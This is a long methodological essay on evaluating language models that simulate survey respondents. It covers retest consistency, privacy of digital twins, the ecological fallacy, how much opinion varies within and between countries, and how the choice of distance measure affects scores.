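Normalised accuracy treats retest consistency as a ceiling, but a model can exceed it. Suppose a person answers yes 80% of the time and no 20% of the time, at random. Two of their answers will agree 68% of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$). A model that always says yes will match 80% of their answers, for a normalised accuracy of 1.18 ($0.8 / 0.68$). A score of 1 therefore doesn't mean the model has captured everything predictable about someone.

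The interval between the two surveys matters too. After two weeks, people may remember what they said before, while after two years many will have changed their minds. On 108 of 131 questions, the participants' consistency over two weeks was higher than the reliability estimated from General Social Survey panels, which re-interview people after two years. Dividing the model's accuracy by a lower consistency would have given the same model a higher score. It is safer to report the model's raw accuracy alongside the participants' retest consistency and the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer.

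The instability of individual answers also suggests that each person has something like their own response distribution, from which a survey usually takes a single draw. This weakens the claim that individual answers are the basic facts, which group distributions only summarize. Defenders of matching individuals can accept this and still say that a person who wavers between yes and no differs from a group in which half the people are sure of yes and half are sure of no.

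### Privacy and who is on the panel

Individual matching requires detailed personal records, and the privacy risk grows as the predictions improve. A twin that accurately predicts someone's views on abortion or religion can reveal opinions that the person chose not to share.

Park and colleagues have not released their interviews or the simulations built from them, and the participants consented only to academic use. Other researchers can apply for the de-identified survey answers. Peng and colleagues published their data and code but withheld the identifiers needed to contact participants, so outside researchers cannot ask the same people new questions. These precautions are sensible, but they make claims about individual matching harder to check than claims about published national figures.

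Consent answers much of the objection for volunteers, but less of it for twins of people who never volunteered. *Synthetic Personalities* notes the lack of published twins built from the mixed panel data that market research firms already hold. Such data could cover many more people, but someone who filled in a customer survey has not agreed to let a model answer for them. Population simulators can avoid this problem. The system in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* uses no interviews or individual training records, but it can't predict what a particular person thinks.

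Detailed records are also expensive to collect. Each of the 1,052 participants received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and games, about $63,000 in total. The two main datasets cover only people in the United States, so researchers can't use them to test whether a model would do as well with individuals in Ghana or Japan.

Even perfect twins would reproduce the panel rather than the country. People without a high school degree made up 2.3% of the interview sample, compared with a target of 10.6%. Each of these roughly 24 people would need a weight of 4.6 for the group to reach the target. For an answer that half of them gave, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points even if the model made no mistakes.

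Richer records seem to help less educated participants. In the 2025 study, twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. With Claude Opus 5.5, the accuracy gap between education groups was 6.9 percentage points when the model had only demographics and 2.7 points when it had interviews and surveys.

Shorter interviews might make broader panels affordable. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript, leaving the equivalent of 24 minutes, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Excerpts from a two-hour conversation may be more revealing than a real 24-minute interview, so someone would have to test shorter interviews directly.

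## The ecological fallacy in model evaluation

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring facts about individuals from figures that describe only groups. Evaluators are tempted to make it because national averages and group shares cost far less than long interviews and are often the only data they have. "Ecological" is an old word for aggregate data, and McSweeney (2013), in *Fashion founded on a flaw*, traces the name to a 1958 critique of Durkheim's research on suicide.

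The ecological fallacy has two forms. The first is applying a group's average to an individual member, such as concluding that a particular Japanese person is collectivist because Japan has a collectivist score. The second is assuming that a correlation between group averages also holds between individuals. For example, if countries with more of one attitude also have more of another, someone might assume that people who hold the first attitude tend to hold the second.

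A group can also have a property that none of its members has. McSweeney repeats the example of a hung jury, which is indecisive as a body because its members are very decisive and disagree.

### Robinson's census figures

The best-known demonstration is Robinson's 1950 paper *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, which compared correlations among persons with correlations among areas. It used 1930 US census data on 97 million people aged ten and over. For the areas, Robinson correlated the percentage of residents who were illiterate with the percentage who were Black and, separately, with the percentage born abroad.

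| Correlation of illiteracy with | Persons | 48 states | Nine regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being born abroad | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

In the census, 16.3% of Black people and 2.7% of white people were illiterate, so race did predict illiteracy, but much more weakly than the state figures suggest. For birthplace, the state figures pointed in the wrong direction. Immigrants were more often illiterate than people born in the country (9.9% against 3.1%), yet states with more immigrants had less illiteracy. Both can be true if immigrants mostly settled in states where the native-born population was unusually literate.

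Robinson explains that group percentages don't show how many people have both traits. New England had 6.7 million people in these data, of whom 76,000 were Black and 244,000 were illiterate. Those totals would be the same whether none of the Black residents were illiterate or all 76,000 were. The actual number was 4,000. The correlation for persons depends on this number, which the correlation for regions doesn't use.

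Robinson allowed that the two correlations could be equal in theory, but thought the necessary conditions almost never occurred in real data.

### Three invented countries

Suppose that nine people in three countries rate their trust in the government and in newspapers from 1 to 7.

| Country | Ratings (government, newspapers) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Low-trust | (1,3), (2,2), (3,1) | (2,2) |
| Medium-trust | (3,5), (4,4), (5,3) | (4,4) |
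| High-trust | (5,7), (6,6), (7,5) | (6,6) |

Within each country, people with more trust in the government have less trust in newspapers, and the correlation is −1. The correlation is +1 across the three country averages and 0.6 across all nine people.

A formula in Robinson's paper, rearranged, connects the three numbers:

$$r_{\text{pooled}} = \eta_X \eta_Y \, r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{1-\eta_X^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_Y^2}\; r_{\text{within}}$$

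Here $\eta_X^2$ and $\eta_Y^2$ are the shares of the variance in each rating that lie between country averages. In the example both are 0.8, so the pooled correlation is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-1) = 0.6$. But *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) estimated that about 80% of the variation in cultural values lies within countries. If both between-country shares were 0.2, the pooled correlation would be −0.6, though the country averages would still correlate at +1.

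Predicting individuals' answers from the country averages would produce large errors. A person who gives the government a 5 gives newspapers a 3 in the medium-trust country and a 7 in the high-trust country, whereas the prediction from the averages is 5 in both.

If we add the two ratings to make a "trust score", everyone in the low-trust country scores 4, everyone in the medium-trust country 8, and everyone in the high-trust country 12. The score separates the countries perfectly but can't distinguish any two people from the same country, even though they disagree about both institutions.

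A correlation between group averages can also disappear among individuals. *Bats, bugs, and babies*, a critique of an epidemiological study based on county data, gives an invented example in which the group averages correlate at 0.998 and the individual values at −0.07.

The reverse mistake, often called the atomistic fallacy, is to draw conclusions about groups from patterns among individuals. A researcher who surveyed only the medium-trust country would find a correlation of −1 and might conclude that countries with more trusted governments have less trusted newspapers. According to *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables*, suspicion of group data has encouraged epidemiologists to believe that individual-level associations are intrinsically more truthful. That belief is wrong when the question is about groups. A digital twin system could reproduce how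 attitudes correlate among individual Americans and still get the differences between countries wrong.

### Hofstede's warning

Hofstede's dimensions describe countries, not individual people, as he said repeatedly. In BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture*, he recalls that he first tried to analyse more than 100,000 IBM questionnaires across individuals. After a long struggle, he found that the data made much more sense as country averages.

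The questions that make up a dimension correlate across those averages, but Hofstede warns that they usually don't correlate across individuals and may even show the opposite relationship, as in the three invented countries. He calls applying the dimensions to individuals "a common error". McSweeney quotes Minkov and Hofstede's 2011 statement that the dimensions are "meaningless as descriptors of individuals".

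Many researchers applied national dimensions to individuals regardless. Hofstede cites a 2006 review by Bradley Kirkman and colleagues in which 100 of 180 studies did so. That count mixes studies that assign people their country's average with studies that measure people's own values. *An overview of Hofstede-inspired country-level culture research in international business since 2006* (Beugelsdijk, Kostova and Roth, 2017) reports that the individual-level studies in the review used a variety of instruments to measure the dimensions. Studies that measure people's own values still assume that a national dimension exists as a trait in individuals.

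Beugelsdijk and colleagues also report that the cruder practice of giving each individual their country's score has steadily declined since 2006. Taras and colleagues, however, describe researchers who add a paragraph about the limitations of country scores and then use them anyway.

Critics also blame the people who created the scores. Brewer and Venaik argue, and McSweeney agrees, that Hofstede and GLOBE both mistakenly describe individuals instead of nations at times when defining their dimensions and discussing their findings. GLOBE is the source of the country scores in Agarwal and colleagues' evaluation. *The Ecological Fallacy in National Culture Research* adds that GLOBE's scales, like Hofstede's, correlate differently across nations than across individuals.

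One attempted solution is to score individuals with a formula derived from country-level data. *What national culture dimension scores for individuals tell us about people* does this for 44,000 people in 54 countries, and each country's average individual score correlates with its original score. This is weak support for using the scores on individuals, because if the formula is linear, averaging people's scores gives the same result as applying the formula to the country's average answers. The agreement is therefore almost guaranteed, and the invented trust score would show it too.

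Individual-level and country-level patterns are sometimes more similar than Hofstede's warning suggests. Fischer, Vauclair and colleagues (2010), in *Are individual-level and country-level value structures different?*, compared the structure of Schwartz's values at both levels, using data from 53 and 66 countries. The structures were substantially similar but not identical, and some of the mismatch came from the limited number of countries. For Schwartz's values, the pattern at one level is a reasonable first guess about the other, but an evaluator still has to check it.

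### National scores and individual users

When told to answer as someone from Jordan, GPT-4o gave answers close to the Jordanian average on the cultural map. This doesn't show that the model represents each Jordanian or gives each of them suitable advice. A model that always answered (4,4) for the medium-trust country would match the country's average exactly, but would match only one person in three.

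*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) uses a country's average survey answer as the standard for advice to an individual user from that country. Three models, including GPT-5.4, received ten dilemmas on topics such as arranged marriage, each ending "What should I do?" In some versions the user added a sentence such as "I am from India." Two other models rated the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). Jeripity Venkata then took the country's average answer to a related World Values Survey question, rescaled it to the same range, and subtracted it from the rating. On women's careers after marriage, India's average was 2.08, so advice rated 3.9 would count as 1.82 points too individualist.

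Across 840 responses, the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the national averages, and the gap was widest for Nigeria, at 1.85. Comparing averages in this way doesn't commit the ecological fallacy. But the scoring also sets a standard for each reply, so to get a perfect score, a model would have to advise an Indian woman about her career according to what Indians on average think of women's careers, whatever she thinks herself. People who ask whether to leave an unhappy marriage are also unlikely to be a random sample of their country. A user's nationality may be a good reason to ask what her family expects, but a model can't infer from it what she wants.

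The size of the gaps also needs checking. Jeripity Venkata compares the advice on two marriage dilemmas with answers to question 45 of the survey's seventh wave, treating that question as a measure of attitudes to divorce. Williams and colleagues, who use the same wave, say question 45 is about respect for authority. If they are right, the study compared the marriage advice with answers about authority rather than divorce.

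Persona prompts can lead evaluators to make a similar mistake. Expecting a typical Mexican answer every time the prompt says "You are from Mexico" treats a summary of the country as a fact about each person in it. The prompt leaves almost everything about the person open, so one answer can't show whether the model has succeeded. In the medium-trust country, for example, real inhabitants answer (3,5), (4,4) and (5,3). An evaluator can ask many times and compare the spread of answers with the spread among Mexicans, or describe a real person in more detail and compare the model's answer with that person's.

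Researchers sometimes prompt a model to answer as a typical member of a group. Williams and colleagues told their model to answer as a person from a given demographic, such as "a person born and raised in a Latin American country", and to match as closely as possible what that person would be likely to say. They then compared 500 answers with the group's full response distribution. A model that followed the instruction literally would give the most likely answer all 500 times and score badly on any question that divides the group.

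Some evaluations guard against the fallacy. Pothugunta and Lalor tested whether a country has a consensus at all, and Jia and colleagues gave separate scores for individuals and for the population.

### Correlations over ten groups

*Beyond Marginal Distributions*, the January 2026 paper by Williams and colleagues, goes beyond single questions and asks whether a model reproduces the connections between them. To illustrate, it says that if respondents who value family highly also value respect for authority, the link may reflect a traditionalist worldview. That sounds like a claim about what goes together in a person's mind, but the calculation works with groups:

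1. Take ten groups from the World Values Survey: men, women, two age bands, people on the political left and right, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans and Middle Easterners.
2. For each group, calculate the average answer to each of 175 questions with ordered options, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
3. For every pair of questions, correlate the ten averages on one question with the ten averages on the other. This gives 15,225 correlations.
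4. Do the same with the model's answers for the ten groups, and compare the two sets of correlations.

A high correlation between family and authority therefore means that groups with a higher average on one tend to have a higher average on the other. Within each group, the two attitudes could still be unrelated or even negatively correlated. The correlations also depend on which groups are compared. Men and women in a worldwide survey probably have similar averages on most questions, while Germans and Middle Easterners often differ greatly, so the correlations may mostly reflect differences between regions and political camps.

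To check whether the human correlations were stable, Williams and colleagues randomly split each group's respondents in half. The two sets of correlations agreed almost perfectly, at 0.999. This shows that the survey measures group averages precisely, but it is not evidence that individuals' beliefs are equally orderly, because averaging removes the differences between individuals.

Williams and colleagues used groups for a practical reason. Their model answered each question separately, so nothing connects its seventeenth answer about family with its seventeenth answer about authority. An evaluator can correlate survey respondents' answers to different questions, but the simulation has no individual respondents for comparison.

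They acknowledge that this loses information and describe an alternative. A model could answer the questions in sequence, with each answer depending on the earlier ones, so that every run produced one respondent's complete questionnaire. Evaluators could then calculate correlations from these simulated respondents instead of from group averages, which would let them analyze individuals and see in finer detail how questions relate. They should also calculate the correlations within each group, because pooling everyone mixes differences between groups with differences between people within them, as the 0.6 in the invented example does. Park and colleagues' finding that simulated Americans were too consistent in their politics relied on respondent-level data of this kind.

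Neither of the two steering methods that Williams and colleagues tested came close to the human correlations. This shows that neither method reproduced every person's answers, because doing so would also have reproduced the group averages and the correlations among them. The failure doesn't show which connections in people's minds the model gets wrong. Success would have shown even less about individuals, since a model can get all the group averages right while giving its simulated people beliefs that don't fit together.

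Later papers can easily omit this distinction. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites the result as a failure to reproduce World Values Survey correlations without mentioning that the correlations are among ten groups.

### Claims that group data support

Group data are the right evidence for claims about groups. They can show that a model's answers are closer to opinion in Finland than in Jordan, or that a prompt moved its answers towards those of older Americans. They can also support claims about how national characteristics are related. Hofstede reports that individualism correlates with national wealth, and power distance with income inequality. All four variables describe countries, so these correlations require no inference about individuals. Taras and colleagues criticise country scores but accept that they may be suitable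 for studying economic indicators that exist only at the national level.

A full response distribution also shows how likely a randomly chosen member is to give each answer. Using those odds is a fallacy only if the evaluator treats them as that person's opinion, or keeps them after learning something that suggests a different answer.

Group shares can set limits on how many individuals hold both of two opinions. If 70% of a country supports one policy and 60% supports another, between 30% and 60% must support both. When the shares are 95% and 90%, at least 85% must support both, so the evaluator knows a good deal about individuals without seeing individual records. These limits are often too wide to be useful, as in New England, where the totals were consistent with any Black illiteracy rate from 0% to 100%.

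According to Taras and colleagues, a country's average can be used in place of its people's own answers only if people within a country differ little from one another and countries differ a lot. Even then, the average supports only guesses about the level of an answer, not about how answers correlate. In the three invented countries, 80% of the variance lies between countries, yet the correlation within each country has the opposite sign from the correlation between country averages.

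## How much people differ within countries and between them

That 80% is a between-country share, the fraction of all the variance in an answer that lies between country averages. Statisticians also call it the intraclass correlation. Real surveys give much lower figures, and defenders and critics of national references disagree mainly about what a low share means. If $V_b$ is the variance between country averages and $V_w$ is the average variance among people within a country, the share is

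$$s = \frac{V_b}{V_b + V_w}$$

The share of variance in answers that lies between countries is 0 when all countries have the same average answer, and 1 when everyone in a country gives the same answer but the countries differ.

Groups A and B from the four-point question can stand for two countries of equal size. Their averages, 3.0 and 2.0, are each 0.5 from the overall average of 2.5, so the variance between them is $0.5^2 = 0.25$. The variance within each country is 1.00, so the total variance is 1.25 and the between-country share is 0.25 / 1.25, or 20%.

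A full point is a wide gap on a four-point scale, but the two populations still overlap a great deal. If we pick one person at random from each country, the person from A gives the higher answer 65% of the time, the same answer 20% of the time, and the lower answer 15% of the time. Knowing someone's country also doesn't help much in guessing their answer. Guessing 2.5 for everyone gives a typical (root-mean-square) error of 1.12, and guessing each country's average reduces it only to 1.00.

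### Estimates for values

Hofstede's own figure is among the lowest. McSweeney quotes Hofstede's 1980 statement that nationality accounted for only 4.2% of the total variance in the IBM data. Gerhart and Fang re-analysed those data in 2005 and also found a very small share, which McSweeney gives as roughly 2% to 4% and Taras and colleagues as 1% to 7%. For individualism, the most studied dimension, McSweeney cites a 2002 review's estimate of 1.2%.

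Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, checked whether such results depend on the questionnaire. They used three datasets that measure values in different ways:

| Questionnaire | Respondents | Countries | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz Value Survey | Students and teachers | 67 | 41,968 |
| Portrait Values Questionnaire | Representative samples | 19, all European | 42,359 |
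| World Values Survey | Representative samples | 62 | 84,887 |

Fischer and Schwartz found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values related to autonomy, competence and relationships with others. Only conformity values seemed suitable for measuring culture as something that members of a society share. The researchers concluded that their results refute strong claims that culture determines values.

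There is no agreed share of variance that culture must explain to count as determining a trait. *Examining Variability in Values Attributed to Culture* therefore compares values with personality, which culture arguably doesn't determine. Among 144,857 workers, language group explained 7% to 17% of the variance in values and 3% to 12% of the variance in personality, and the difference was not statistically significant. There were only 31 language groups, though, and languages such as English and Spanish are spoken in many countries, so these figures may miss differences between countries that share a language.

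The best-known estimate comes from Taras and colleagues, who combined 558 studies that used Hofstede's framework. They found that 16% to 21% of the variance was between countries, depending on the dimension, and concluded that national averages are poor estimates of individuals' values. But each of their data points is the average of a sample, such as a group of students or managers. The percentages therefore describe variance among sample averages, not individuals, and the remaining 79% to 84% is variation among samples from the same country.

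Country probably accounts for a smaller share of the variance among individual people than among sample averages, because averaging removes most of the disagreement within each sample. If the variance is 0.2 between countries, 0.8 between samples from the same country, and 4.0 between people in the same sample, country accounts for about 20% of the variance among large-sample averages (0.2 out of 1.0) but only 4% among people (0.2 out of 5.0). Taras and colleagues' figure and Hofstede's 4.2% could therefore both be correct.

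*Culture as a consequence* (Steel and Taras, 2010), an earlier meta-analysis of 508 studies, found that up to 90% of the variance lay within countries. The estimates vary, but none supports using a country's average to describe the people who live there.

### Religion and sexuality against economics and science

Most of these estimates concern abstract values, while model evaluations also cover abortion, immigration, trust and other topics. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, calculated the share separately for 243 World Values Survey variables, using data from 87,882 people in 59 countries. They repeated the analysis for 139 of these variables after adding the European Values Study, for a total of 147,260 people in 88 countries. They sorted the questions by topic, using both the survey's own sections and the judgments of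 20 people recruited online.

*Cross-cultural differences in a global "survey of world views"* (Saucier, Kenner and colleagues, 2015) took a similar approach with 281 questions from 17 sources, including a set about everyday customs that the researchers added. Almost all respondents were college students, and the main analysis covered 30 countries. The table combines the two studies.

| Topic | Average between-country share | Respondents |
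|---|---|---|
| Religious belief and practice | 34% | Students |
| Sexuality | 31% | General population |
| Religion | 26% | General population |
| Ethnic nationalism | 23% | Students |
| Everyday customs, such as drinking and sleeping arrangements | 22% | Students |
| Corruption | 17% | General population |
| Migration | 17% | General population |
| Family values | 16% | Students |
| Economy | 13% | General population |
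| Individualism and collectivism | 10% | Students |
| Science and technology | 9% | General population |
| Schwartz's values | 8% | Students |
| Personality | 7% | Students |

The share for sexuality is more than twice the share for economic questions. When Palikot and colleagues used the survey's own sections instead of the judges' topics, the average share for economic values fell below 10%. The share for opinions on which qualities children should learn was also below 10%.

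The World Values Survey asks how important various things are in people's lives, including family and religion. Palikot and colleagues found that differences between countries account for an extremely low share of the variation in answers about family and an extremely high share for religion. The two questions have the same form, so a general habit of choosing high or low answers would affect both and probably can't explain so large a difference.

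Countries differ more on religious practice than on the topics cross-cultural psychologists study most. In the student survey, no question about Schwartz's values or individualism and collectivism had a share above 20%. The highest share, 39%, was for how often people pray, meditate or study scripture in private, along with how often they attend religious meetings. Someone who knows only the research on values would therefore underestimate how much nationality matters for religion.

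Even on these topics, people within a country differ more than countries do. Palikot and colleagues found no variable with a share above 50%.

### What raises or lowers the share

Random errors, such as ticking the wrong box, add to the variance among individuals but hardly affect national averages, so they lower the share of variance that lies between countries. If the errors are unrelated to country, the observed share equals the true share multiplied by the reliability of the answers, which is the fraction of their variance that isn't error. With a reliability of 0.7, a true share of 20% would appear as 14%. Taras and colleagues didn't correct for this because most of the studies they combined didn't report reliability. Measurement error can't explain Hofstede's low share, however, since even if half the variance in the IBM answers were error, the corrected share would be only 8.4%.

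Response style, such as a tendency to agree with every statement, can raise or lower the share. Saucier and colleagues standardised each person's answers to remove differences in how people use the scale. The average share over all 281 questions fell from 12% to 10%, and the share for religion fell from 34% to 26%. But the share for a question about whether people in the respondent's society drink a lot of alcohol rose from 19% to 24%, perhaps because response style had been hiding part of a real difference. Standardising may also remove some real differences, so the true figure for religion could lie between 26% and 34%. Fischer and Schwartz ruled out response style as an explanation for their results.

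The wording of a question can also affect the between-country share. Hofstede asked people about their own values, while the GLOBE project asked managers to describe their society. Gerhart (2008), in *How Much Does National Culture Constrain Organizational Culture?*, expects people who describe their society to agree more with their compatriots, since they may all report what is typical or even stereotypical there. This would raise the share without making people's own values more alike. The student survey suggests that asking about the country does not always produce a high share. Its questions on everyday customs ask about "this society" and have a share of 22%. Its questions on how strictly a country enforces its norms also ask about the country, but their share is only 7%.

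The share also depends on which countries the researcher includes. Suppose a third country of the same size joins A and B, and a quarter of its people choose each of the four options. The total variance is still 1.25, but the variance between countries falls to 0.17 and the share drops from 20% to 13%, even though the answers in A and B are the same as before. Palikot and colleagues saw a related effect in real data when they added the European survey: the new shares for individual variables correlated only 0.60 with those from the original 59 countries. An evaluator who compares five countries should calculate the share for those five rather than copy a worldwide figure.

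The choice of respondents has a less predictable effect. Students in different countries may resemble one another more than their populations do, which would lower the share of variation that lies between countries. But students are also more alike within each country than the general population is, for example in age and education, which would raise that share.

Finally, dividing people into more groups tends to raise the share of variance between groups. Taras and colleagues acknowledge that country had an unfair advantage in their analysis, with 32 categories against five to ten for most other traits. Some of this advantage comes from chance. If countries did not differ at all, the raw share in a sample (known as eta-squared) would still average about

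$$\frac{k-1}{N-1}$$

for $k$ groups and $N$ observations. With 30 countries and 7,800 students this is only 0.4%, but with 32 countries and 600 sample averages it is about 5%. The intraclass correlation, if estimated properly, corrects for this.

Taras and colleagues also compared F-statistics, which take the number of groups into account when testing whether group averages differ by more than chance. For masculinity, Hofstede's term for an emphasis on competition and success, country accounted for 18.5% of the variance and occupation for 12.8%. They still judged occupation the more meaningful grouping because its F-statistic was 18.3, against 6.2 for country. This conclusion is weak because an F-statistic does not measure the size of an effect, as Gerhart points out when criticizing other studies. Their evidence on power distance is stronger, because seven broad occupations accounted for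 about half of the variance among sample averages, much more than the 32 countries did.

### Why averages can differ when people overlap

A low share of variance between countries is compatible with Akaliyski and colleagues' finding that towns and regions cluster by nation, because averaging changes that share. The case for national averages relies on results such as this one.

Suppose a researcher draws $n$ people at random from each country and averages their answers. Differences between countries remain in full, but the variance due to differences among people shrinks to $V_w/n$. The fraction of the variance among these averages that reflects real differences between countries is then

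$$\frac{V_b}{V_b + V_w/n} = \frac{n\,s}{1+(n-1)\,s}$$

If 20% of the variance in answers to a question is between countries, the reliability of a national average is 0.71 with 10 people per country and 0.996 with 1,000. A survey of 1,000 people per country will therefore rank countries almost perfectly on that question, even though most of the disagreement is within countries.

The table shows how overlap and reliability vary with the share. The overlap figures assume two equally large countries whose answers follow bell curves of the same width.

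| Between-country share | Chance that a random person from the higher-scoring country scores higher | Reliability, 10 people per country | Reliability, 1,000 people per country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2% (Hofstede's figure) | 62% | 0.30 | 0.978 |
| 20% (countries A and B) | 76% | 0.71 | 0.996 |
| 31% (sexuality) | 83% | 0.82 | 0.998 |

Even when differences between countries account for 4.2% of the variance, a large survey can measure the differences between national averages precisely. But someone using two people's scores to guess which of them comes from the higher-scoring country would be right only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The last column therefore supports defenders of national averages and the second supports critics, although both describe the same data.

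The formula assumes random samples from each country's population, but the studies that Taras and colleagues combined did not use such samples. If country accounted for 20% of the variance among individuals and each study had drawn 100 people at random, country would have accounted for 96% of the variance among the sample averages. It actually accounted for 16% to 21%, which shows how much a result can depend on whether researchers happened to survey students, clerks or managers.

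### Schwartz and Greenfield on national culture

Values vary much more within countries than between them, which is awkward for anyone who defines culture as the values that members of a society share. Schwartz's 2014 article, *Rethinking the Concept and Measurement of Societal Culture*, starts from this observation and acknowledges that it challenges the usual view of culture as a system of shared meanings.

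Schwartz separated a society's culture from the values of its members. He treats culture as the norms behind institutions such as schools, markets and laws. These norms put pressure on everyone in the society, but people respond differently according to their temperament and circumstances. A national average can then indicate the direction of the pressure even if few people hold the average view.

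This makes the low share much less of a problem for national averages, but it limits what matching an average can prove. A model that reproduces Japan's average would match an indicator of the norms Japanese people live under. It might still be wrong about how many of them accept those norms.

Greenfield (2013), in *Sociodemographic Differences Within Countries Produce Variable Cultural Values*, accepts the same data but argues that values adapt to conditions such as wealth, education and urban life. Because these conditions vary greatly inside every country, values do too, and people in similar circumstances should hold similar values wherever they live. On this view, groups still share a culture, but those groups need not be nations.

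Taras and colleagues similarly suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may have work values closer to those of a lawyer in Shanghai than to those of a construction worker a few blocks away. Their occupational results for power distance support this. However, the example applies only to the values in Hofstede's framework, and it is less plausible for religion and sexuality, where a much higher share of the variation is between countries. Differences in social make-up also don't seem to fully explain the differences between countries. When Wightman and colleagues gave their samples from European countries roughly the same mix of people, the differences in how closely the countries matched language models hardly changed.

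Greenfield also argues that globalisation has made countries more alike in schooling, technology and urban life, while widening the gap between rich and poor within them. The share of variation that lies between countries should therefore have fallen, and Greenfield doubts that researchers would have obtained Fischer and Schwartz's results a few decades earlier.

Hofstede's 4.2%, from surveys conducted around 1970, is evidence against this. The comparison is imperfect because his respondents all worked for one company and answered different questions. *Worldwide divergence of values* also found that countries have moved further apart on tolerance and self-expression, with rich Western countries pulling away from the rest. A fair test would be to calculate the share for the same questions and countries over several decades.

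### Choosing a reference question by question

The shares vary so widely that no single reference suits every question in a survey. An evaluator with individual survey records can calculate the share for each question before testing a model, using the survey's weights and only the countries in the evaluation. Published tables of country scores usually don't contain enough information for this calculation. According to Taras and colleagues, cross-cultural studies rarely report standard deviations, and Gerhart notes that neither Hofstede nor GLOBE gives the variance within each country.

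When the share of variance between countries is high, as it is for sexuality and religion, the evaluator needs a separate reference for each country. A model that gave the worldwide average everywhere would be wrong about many countries, and one that confused Sweden with Jordan would make large errors. But even on these topics, about 70% of the variance lies within countries, so the national mean alone isn't enough.

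When the between-country share is low, a good national score is weak evidence that the model knows the country. On a question about science, a model that gave the same worldwide distribution for every country might come close to most of them. Cao and colleagues' control, which replaces the country in the prompt with a random one, is useful here. If the score barely changes, either the model has learned little about the country or the country differs little from others, and the between-country share helps to distinguish these explanations.

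The between-country share also limits how much a country prompt can help predict individuals. If a model is given only a person's nationality, its best prediction is the country's average. Compared with predicting the overall average for everyone, this reduces the mean squared error by exactly the between-country share, which is about 9% for science and technology. A model that does much better than this must be using other information about the person.

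A low between-country share doesn't necessarily make subgroups the right target, because disagreement within a country may not follow any recorded trait. The evaluator can check by applying the same formula with subgroup averages in place of country averages. Taras and colleagues found that almost all the variation lay within age groups and within each sex, so separate references for men and women would add little for the values they studied. If no recorded trait accounts for a substantial share of the variation, the remaining options are to use the full national distribution or to match individuals.

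Benchmarks often average over questions that vary widely in how much of the disagreement is between countries rather than within them. The ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map include ones about the importance of God, homosexuality and abortion, which are among the topics on which countries differ most. A model's distance from a country on that map may therefore be a poor guide to how well it represents the country on economics or science. Separate scores for each topic would show these differences.

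The between-country share is based on averages, so it can also miss large differences between national distributions. Suppose half the people in one country answer 1 and half answer 4, while in another country half answer 2 and half answer 3. Both averages are 2.5, so the between-country share is zero. But the two countries have no answers in common, so the total variation distance between their distributions is 1, the largest possible. An evaluator should therefore compare the countries' full distributions as well as their averages before replacing national references with a worldwide one.

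## Which distance measure suits which target

If one country's answers are split evenly between 1 and 4 and another's between 2 and 3, the two countries have the same average but no answers in common. If an evaluator treats the first as the truth and the second as a model's output, the model gets a perfect score on a measure that compares averages and the worst possible score on one that compares how much the answers overlap. The choice of measure can also change which of two models scores better.

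### A reversal

On a four-point question, half the people in a country answer 1 and half answer 4, so the true distribution is (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5). Model P answers 2 half the time and 3 half the time, giving (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). Model Q always answers 1, giving (1, 0, 0, 0).

| Measure | Model P | Model Q | Closer to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0 | 1.5 | P |
| Earth Mover's Distance | 0.33 | 0.50 | P |
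| Total variation distance | 1.00 | 0.50 | Q |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 1.00 | 0.31 | Q |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence, people to model | infinite | infinite | neither |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence, model to people | infinite | 0.69 | Q |

Turning P's answers into the true distribution requires moving all the probability one step, so P's Earth Mover's Distance is 1. Q's is larger, at 1.5, because half the probability has to move three steps. Total variation measures only how much probability has to move, regardless of how far. It is 1 for P, which never gives an answer that anyone in the country gave, and 0.5 for Q.

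Both models are bad. P doesn't show that the country is divided, and Q leaves out one of the two camps. P is better for estimating average support for a tax, but Q at least describes one camp correctly.

### What each measure ignores

The difference in means doesn't capture the spread or shape of a distribution. It also works only for answers that can be averaged, so it can't be used for a question about which party someone supports.

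The difference in means, divided by the length of the scale, can never exceed the Earth Mover's Distance, and any remainder comes from spread or shape. For Q, the scaled difference in means is 1.5 / 3 = 0.50, which accounts for the whole distance. For P it is 0, so the whole 0.33 comes from the missing extremes. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which compares simulated and human business decisions, also separates errors in the average from errors in spread. This is worth doing routinely, because a change to a model can fix one without fixing the other.

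The Earth Mover's Distance fails when the options have no natural order. Suppose the four options are political parties, and the questionnaire lists them in the order 1, 4, 2, 3. The answers are the same, but P's distance rises from 0.33 to 0.67 and Q's falls from 0.50 to 0.17, so Q now scores better than P. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (Hong, Caldas and Liu, 2025) points out that this measure requires a meaningful distance between options, which many multiple-choice questions lack.

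The usual formula for Earth Mover's Distance treats every step between neighboring options as the same size, even when the options are unevenly spaced. The alignment score that Wightman and colleagues used in Europe does the same. For example, suppose a question on internet use has the options "never", "monthly", "weekly" and "daily". One model puts 10% of people in "weekly" who belong in "daily", and another puts 10% in "never" who belong in "monthly". Both have an Earth Mover's Distance of 0.033, but the first model's average is off by about 2.6 days online per month and the second's by 0.1. When the options stand for real quantities, the evaluator can use those quantities as positions on the scale. Options like "agree" and "strongly agree" have no such quantities, and equal steps between them are a convention.

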